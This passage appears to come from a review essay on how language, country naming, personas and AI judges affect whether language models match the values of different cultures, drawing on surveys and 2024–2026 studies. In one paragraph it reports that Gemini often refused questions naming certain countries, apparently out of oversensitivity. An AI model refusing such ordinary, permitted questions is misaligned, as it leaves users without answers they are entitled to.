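Naming the country in an Arabic prompt makes clear which society it concerns, but may not improve the answer. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are the hardest test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain the differences between them. None of the four models Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced the difference found in the survey, in English or in Arabic, even when the prompt named the country.

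Some benchmarks can't reveal this failure. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) compares answers in Arabic with Hofstede's scores, which include a single value for "Arab Countries", so a model that treats Moroccans and Saudis as identical doesn't score any lower for it.

Countries may also benefit from sharing a language. Kazemi and colleagues paired Spanish with Peru and Portuguese with Brazil, and asked in English about the United States. When they removed these three pairs, the link between text and error rates weakened. They suggest that countries such as Peru benefit from text written in the same language elsewhere. This is plausible, since a model trained on a lot of Spanish will at least interpret the question correctly and answer it fluently. But the link might have weakened anyway, because removing English takes away the most extreme value, and a narrower range usually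 lowers a correlation.

### Standard language and daily speech

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that prompts in a population's own dialect could help where several cultures share a language, but their prompts for Egypt were in Modern Standard Arabic. No study seems to have compared prompts in Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic on survey questions yet.

Dialect could help in two ways. Egyptian Arabic points to Egypt, whereas formal Arabic could come from any Arab country. Egyptians also use their dialect for jokes, family matters and arguments online, so training text in the dialect may contain opinions that they seldom express in formal Arabic. To separate these effects, researchers would have to name Egypt in both the dialect prompt and the formal one. If the dialect prompt still produced better answers, the improvement would have to come from more than identifying the country. Dialect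 could also make the answers worse, because less text is written in Egyptian Arabic and its spelling varies.

The survey's wording can also be unfamiliar. A native speaker who checked the Shona questionnaire for Kazemi and colleagues found wording that people don't normally use. In the Hausa version, the word used for crime means terrorism, and the Swahili word used for religion, *imani*, doesn't fully convey that meaning. Kazemi and colleagues also mention that speakers of languages with little text often mix in words from a larger language such as English. A questionnaire or prompt written purely in the standard form therefore doesn't quite match how people talk.

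### How well the model uses the language

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a better command of a language leads to higher cultural fidelity. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The model had to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts named no country.

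GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against, which gave the share in favour of each topic. The researchers ranked the topics by these shares and correlated the ranking with the one in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The best correlations were around 0.4, while most correlations between the real populations of different countries were 0.7 to 0.95. So the imaginary people a model generated in Danish resembled real Danes less than the people of most other countries in the study do.

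Rystrøm and colleagues measured language skill by the models' scores on standard language tests. With Gemma, greater skill was associated with a closer match in all four languages. With the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Skill had no significant relationship with match in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched significantly worse. They suggest there may be a threshold below which skill helps a model follow instructions and use what it knows, and above which other things matter more. This fits the results, since the smallest Gemma model has only 2 billion parameters, but three models per family are too few to establish it.

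Consistency predicted the match better than skill did. The researchers measured consistency by correlating a model's positions on the same topics across repeated answers. A 0.1 increase in consistency went with an increase of about 0.06 in the match. Repeated samples from the human survey data correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models were less consistent than that, especially outside English.

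There is a mathematical reason why inconsistent answers match people poorly. Random variation limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(model's consistency × survey's consistency)

Suppose the survey's consistency is 0.81 and the model's is 0.25. Even if the model's average answers matched the population perfectly, the expected correlation would be only √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45. A low score in Danish may therefore reflect inconsistent answers more than errors about Danish values. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers reduces this problem without adding to the model's knowledge. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), which used the Values Survey Module, reports that differences in the values models express correlate with differences in how well they generate text.

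Some models leaned towards the United States even in languages spoken mostly in one country. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch as clear cases of such languages. In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than the Dutch, and in Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes. None of the models leaned towards the United States in Portuguese, which several countries share. If a shared language were the main obstacle, the lean should have been more common in Portuguese than in Danish or Dutch.

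Some models can't be used in such tests. Rystrøm and colleagues dropped versions of Llama and Mistral that couldn't follow the instructions or always answered in English. Llama 3 also answered some of Kharchenko and colleagues' translated dilemmas in English. Leaving out such models makes weak command of a language look rarer than it is.

Refusals are a less reliable sign that a model has a weak command of a language. In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly ever refused to answer. Claude refused occasionally, mostly in Arabic, and Gemini refused often when the prompt named a country, especially in Arabic and to a lesser extent in Russian and Hindi. Weak Arabic can't explain Gemini's refusals, because when it did answer, its forecasts for the three Arab countries were the best of any model. More likely, its safety training makes it treat questions about religion or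 politics as more sensitive when they concern certain countries.

### Languages without a survey to compare with

There is little evidence on African and South Asian languages, and most of it concerns the largest ones. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Yoruba, Malayalam, and English* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini and a small Gemma model, tested on Hofstede's dimensions, both struggled more in Yoruba and Malayalam than in English. But in all three languages the models scored too high on masculinity and too low on long-term orientation and indulgence, which suggests a default shared across languages more than a lack of training text. The size of these errors also depends on the constants in Hofstede's formulas, so they are hard to interpret.

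The evidence for Indigenous languages is anecdotal. Kazemi and colleagues got the idea for their study during a project in Paraguay, where people often told them that AI models don't understand Paraguayan values "because they don't speak Guarani". They couldn't test this because Paraguay did not take part in wave 7 of the World Values Survey.

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are in the same position. The WVS interviews people in each country's official languages, so most languages in countries such as India and Nigeria have no benchmark. Languages that are included may still have too few interviews, and Kazemi and colleagues used a language only if at least 175 people had answered in it. The survey of everyday norms that Eriksson and colleagues used covers 90 societies with 41 questionnaires. Spoken varieties such as Egyptian Arabic have no benchmark of their own, because the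 survey data record the language only as Arabic.

Using a country's average instead can be misleading. Nigeria's average combines Hausa speakers in the largely Muslim north with people in the largely Christian south, and a model that matched it in Hausa might be wrong about both. Ratings by members of a community are a more practical substitute. *Toward Cultural Alignment* compared AI judges with Hausa and AmaXhosa raters without needing a national survey. The judges agreed fairly well with the Hausa raters, even though Hausa has one of the smallest shares of websites among the languages Kazemi and colleagues tested. This is another reason to doubt that the amount of text explains everything.

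## Whether a closer survey match carries over to advising and judging

A survey score measures how closely a model's answers to fixed questions match a population's. People who ask for advice have a particular problem, belong to particular groups within their country and may disagree with most of their neighbours. A prompt that brings a model closer to a country's survey answers might therefore not improve its advice.

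Many scores compare only averages, which can hide disagreement within a country. If half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, a model that alternates between 5 and 6 matches the average of 5.5 exactly, although nobody in the country holds a middling view. Even a big change in a model's answers can go in the wrong direction, as JEV's did when Asseri and Asseri switched the questions to Arabic.

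### Disagreement within a country

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, measured disagreement between groups within Singapore. They divided the 2,012 Singaporeans in wave 7 of the World Values Survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, which gave 98 overlapping groups of at least 30 people. They then found each group's most common answer to 214 questions. The groups disagreed most about religion and least about trust and membership of organisations. When asked how worried they were about a war, women over 35 most often answered "very much", while younger women and men of all ages most often answered "not much". A model that chose an answer between the two would match none of these groups.

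The researchers told models to answer as a typical Singaporean from a given group, for example a Chinese Buddhist. Across 48 groups defined by two traits, GPT-4.1 chose the group's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Even this figure may overstate how well it distinguishes between groups, because all the groups had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions, and a model could get those right by treating all Singaporeans alike.

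The models did better at answering as people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. Seven small open models gave the right answer 48.9% of the time for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44. The survey has 41 respondents in that Malay group, so a few people could change its most common answers. But all four Malay age groups were among the five lowest of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, and one small sample is unlikely to explain that.

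Training the open models on the survey answers of 50 other groups raised their average accuracy from 45.0% to 62.4% and reduced the average size of their errors. Before training, the error for the best-matched group was 28% smaller than for the worst-matched group. After training, it was about 34% smaller. A model can thus become more accurate about Singapore as a whole while the relative gap between its best-matched and worst-matched groups widens.

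A persona that gives only age, sex and class doesn't specify what the person values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas that describe values directly. They took real respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned each answer into a short description. The model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged the answers over many personas. They tested 12 models on ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden.

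For most combinations of model and country, these value-based personas predicted the country's average answers better than naming the country or giving a demographic persona did. The gains were largest for countries that the models otherwise predicted badly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference. The method needs a survey of the country because it works by supplying information about people's values, as Wang and colleagues' most effective norms did.

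The simulated answers still varied much less than real people's. A common remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T, with T above 1, but this usually also moves the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for that with a second factor:

new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

where r is the number of the option on the scale, and β is the value that keeps the average answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 1%, 81% and 18%, which makes the average answer 2.17. With T = 2, flattening alone gives 7.0%, 63.2% and 29.8%, and the average rises to 2.23. With the correction, the probabilities are 8.7%, 65.5% and 25.7%, and the average is 2.17 again.

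Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the spread of the simulated answers came much closer to that of real ones. But the correction only adds the right amount of disagreement and doesn't identify which people disagree. Abels and colleagues don't claim that their method predicts individuals, but an adviser deals with individuals.

Differences within a country can be almost as large as those between countries. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a questionnaire about ten basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The gap between cultures would probably be wider if the study had included countries outside Asia.

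### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested whether language and country affect the advice models give. Its author, Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, wrote ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to take a job abroad when ageing parents need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Venkata averaged their scores.

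The baseline presented the dilemmas in English without naming a country, and it scored 4.23. For nine countries, the models also received the dilemmas in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence.

| Country | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
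| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

On average, using the local language alone lowered the score by 0.29, and naming the country in English lowered it by 0.52. Once the prompt named the country, the language made almost no difference. Most experiments that used survey questions about values found something similar. India is the main exception, because Hindi alone had nearly the full effect. Spanish alone had little effect, perhaps because it isn't specific to Mexico, but that can't explain why Japanese alone had less effect than naming Japan.

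The models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. With the country named, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. Both results are borderline after accounting for the testing of three models. GPT-5.4's change of 0.09 was not significant. Venkata translated the dilemmas with Google Translate, so the translations may have caused some of the changes.

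The audit's main result is that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist. These gaps are much harder to trust than the comparison between prompts.

Part of the contrast between Japan and Nigeria comes from the scale itself. Japan's survey value is exactly 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the models' advice to Japanese users could only match it or fall below it. Nigeria's value is 1.00 or 1.09 for four dilemmas, so the advice there was almost bound to be more individualist. These values probably show where a country stands relative to others, since a literal 5.00 would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the same extreme answer.

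The survey questions don't seem to fit the dilemmas either. The paper lists question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce, but in the wave 7 questionnaire it is about greater respect for authority. Question 71, listed as deference to authority, is about confidence in the government, and question 75, listed as gender roles, is about confidence in universities. The values look more like answers to the wave 7 questions than to the ones the paper describes. For instance, Germany comes out as more traditional than South Korea on "gender roles".

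The wording of the dilemmas also favours individualist advice. The newly married woman whose husband wants her to stay at home writes, "I do not want to give up my career." Advice that takes her wishes seriously will sound individualist in any country. It is also not obvious that an adviser should side with most of her compatriots against her. Finding out whether naming Nigeria improves the advice would require asking Nigerians with such problems.

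*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covered 12 languages other than English, found that personas and local languages also change advice in different ways. Two model judges agreed on the direction of 12 of the 13 average differences on a subset of the data, so the differences don't depend on one judge. Like the audit's scores, these differences describe how the advice changes, not whether it suits the people who receive it. No study seems to have tested anthropological prompting on requests for advice.

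### Grading by a community's values

Suppose a developer wants a model to judge advice by the values of people in Jordan. The model has to rate a chatbot's answer to a user there, an eldest child who asked whether to take a job abroad even though their parents need help. The chatbot recommended going. Each technique changes the model's instructions in a different way.

| Version | Instructions to the judge |
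|---|---|
| Plain | In English: rate how appropriate the advice is, from 1 to 5 |
| Native-language | The same instructions and scale in Arabic |
| Cultural framing | In English: predict how appropriate people in Jordan would find the advice, from 1 to 5 |
| Anthropological | In English: the seven points, a persona of one Jordanian, a request for a paragraph on how this person would see the advice, then the rating |

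The advice should stay in one language, or the judges would be grading different texts. Another version should combine Arabic with the cultural framing, since Arabic alone doesn't specify Jordan. The anthropological version has to run many times with different personas, because each run simulates one person's opinion. The average rating is the prediction for Jordan, and the spread predicts how much Jordanians disagree.

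Checking the judge would require Jordanians of different ages, classes and regions to rate the same answers without seeing the judge's scores. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of five people's ratings has a standard error of 0.45, which is too large to detect a half-point difference reliably. With 30 people, the standard error is 0.18. People from another country, such as the United States, should also rate the answers, because a prompt about Jordan should improve the match with Jordanians more than the match with Americans. Some of the answers should be ones that many Jordanians would dislike, because otherwise a judge that always gives high marks would look accurate.

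The raters also need a precise question. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A judge that learns which answers Jordanians prefer may therefore learn little about Jordanian values. The question should also specify whether raters are to report their own view or what they think their community expects. The two differed in the four Asian cultures, and models simulating the participants came closer to what people thought their community expected.

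Raters can also show where a judge goes wrong. In *JuICE* (2026), people marked the passages of an answer that contained cultural errors, so their marks can be compared with the errors a judge identifies.

### Tests of judges

*Jury Duty* is the closest existing test of these prompts, although its judges rated images. It used 626 generated pictures of food, clothes and buildings, half with American and half with Chinese content. Five American and five Chinese raters answered a question about each picture on a five-point scale. One example was food from a convenience store, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh meals. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, but the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12.

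Six models rated the pictures with instructions in English and in Chinese, and with an American persona, a Chinese persona or no persona. Naming the culture again mattered much more than the language. The average error was 0.81 points when the persona matched the picture's culture and 1.09 with a mismatched persona. Switching the language changed the correlation with people's ratings by less than 0.06, and a more detailed persona added almost nothing.

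On Chinese pictures, even an American persona moved only one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, past the midpoint between Chinese and American taste, and only slightly. The models rarely gave a rating of 1 or 2. On the 213 items that Americans rated 2 or lower overall, only 10% to 24% of the models' ratings were that low, depending on the model. The most effective American persona raised this to between 22% and 27%. Chinese raters liked the Chinese pictures more than Americans did, so the models' ratings were much closer to theirs, with an average error of 0.94 against the Chinese ratings and 1.83 against the American ones. This was true even of models from American companies. Much of the apparent agreement with Chinese taste may therefore be only a tendency to give high ratings. On pictures that Americans liked and Chinese raters disliked, the same tendency would bring the models closer to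 the Americans. Showing the models examples of real people's ratings didn't remove it.

Generous marking is also a problem with text. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's marks for 1,238 answers with a human annotator's, using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 on one of the four criteria but only about 0.1 on two others. On those two, the human's average mark was 0.05 and Gemini's was at least 0.51. Agreement on one aspect of an answer therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest, though a single annotator can't represent the Igbo.

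In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI system's replies showed problems such as stereotyping or encouraging delusions. In one scenario, a user blamed an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The AI system named medical causes first but agreed to help record the symptoms and a visit to a healer. Reasonable people can disagree about whether this encourages the belief. Of 11 questions of this kind, only one got the same majority answer in all 12 countries, and four got opposite answers in different countries.

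The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the majority answers at a kappa of 0.63. All four judges did better in countries where the annotators agreed more with one another, such as Nigeria. However, each country had only five annotators, so one or two people could change its majority. The scenarios were also adapted to each country, which may account for some of the differences between countries, and everything was in English.

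A judge does better when it doesn't have to work out the community's values. Arif and colleagues gave their two judges a written description of the relevant custom and asked whether the advice followed it. The judges agreed with human annotators in about 86% of cases, with a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73, but the annotators were applying the same description, which is easier than predicting what people in a country would think. The judge in Tan and colleagues' Singapore study agreed with people at 0.63 on whether an answer expressed the value recorded in the survey, but only at 0.32 on whether it sounded like the person described.

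Where human raters disagree, no judge can match them all. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the raters' agreement on AI-made stories was 0.81 for Hausa and only 0.33 for Xichangana, where 1 is perfect agreement. For AmaXhosa it was at least 0.60, but none of the judges' scores reliably followed the community's ratings, so disagreement among the raters probably isn't the main reason for that mismatch. *CURE* (2025) reports a good overall match between a model judge and human raters, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.81. Among cases of strong disagreement between them, the largest share, 38%, concerned fine distinctions between subgroups.

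None of these experiments tested the anthropological prompt on a judge, and no such test seems to exist. *Jury Duty* offers direct evidence on local-language instructions, but only for images and one pair of countries.

### The anthropologists' objection

Some anthropologists think better surveys and more raters would still miss what matters. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues examine 20 benchmarks and object to treating countries as cultures, because politics, migration and colonial history produced today's borders. One benchmark groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand together, and another treats Arabic as the language of a single "Middle Eastern culture".

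They also object to the idea that a culture has one correct answer. Many benchmarks treat the majority's judgement as the truth and other answers as errors, whereas anthropologists regard disagreement as a normal part of cultural life. On this view, a judge that rewards only the majority position misrepresents the community even if it predicts that position perfectly. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues warn that using models as "cultural judges" without checking them against people makes the problem worse.

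The deeper objection is that culture consists of what people do in particular situations. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, illustrate this with an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but a wink is a message, and only someone who knows the situation can tell them apart. Similarly, a son who says "as you wish, father" could be expressing respect, resignation or sarcasm, and you couldn't tell which from his answer to a survey question about obedience.

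Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions, not as a property of a model. It occurs when a reply fits what the user meant and the user finds it culturally meaningful. A model could score 90% on a benchmark and still fail to produce such replies. The researchers recommend limiting a system to well-defined contexts and studying it there with ethnographic methods, such as observing how people from different backgrounds use it.

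The usual reply is that averages are crude but anyone can check them. When GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions, comparing its answers with survey data revealed the error, and researchers can run the same test on the next model. An ethnographer's judgment takes longer, depends more on who makes it and is harder to repeat for every new version. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues accept part of this argument, granting that surveys allow large-scale comparisons and that the nation can still be useful as one layer among several.

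The objection is strongest against inferring from a good survey score that a model will give good advice. It is a weaker reason to stop using surveys to find mistakes. Orlowski and colleagues also go too far if they mean that nothing general can be said about a model. A developer has to estimate how a system will behave in future conversations, and can reasonably base that estimate on a sample of conversations from a well-defined setting, rated by people who know that setting.

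### Values in concrete situations

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published Re³Culture, a dataset meant to combine the two approaches. It has the large samples and comparable answers of a survey, but its questions are about situations. Participants chose questions that they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get different answers elsewhere. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote a response and listed what would be inappropriate. They did this once to give their own views and once to give what they thought their community expected. The dataset includes more than 6,000 such questions, along with the same people's answers to standard value questionnaires.

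Someone who values tradition more than independence in a questionnaire may not rank tradition higher when deciding about a family matter. Questionnaire answers correctly predicted the order of two values in specific situations only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So even a model that reproduced everyone's answers perfectly would be a poor guide to what they would put first in a given situation.

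The method may explain part of this weak result. A language model sorted the values that participants named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would push the figure towards 50%. The questionnaire is also more abstract than many World Values Survey items, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and those items might predict decisions better. But participants' priorities did change with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.201 compared with 0.153), and gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices (0.361 compared with 0.115).

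The same advice can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean participant was concerned with accuracy and the Chinese participant with public safety and social order. A judge that compared only their conclusions would treat the two participants as identical, and might guess wrong about a case where accurate news threatened public order.

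Re³Culture covers only four Asian cultures, its samples don't exactly represent their populations, and GPT-5.2 filtered the questions before the participants saw them. It may also exaggerate the differences between cultures, because people picked questions on which they expected cultures to differ. Still, it could provide the test that both prompting techniques lack. A researcher could give a model one of these questions in English or Korean, with or without the seven anthropological points, and check whether its ranking of the values comes closer to Koreans' rankings.
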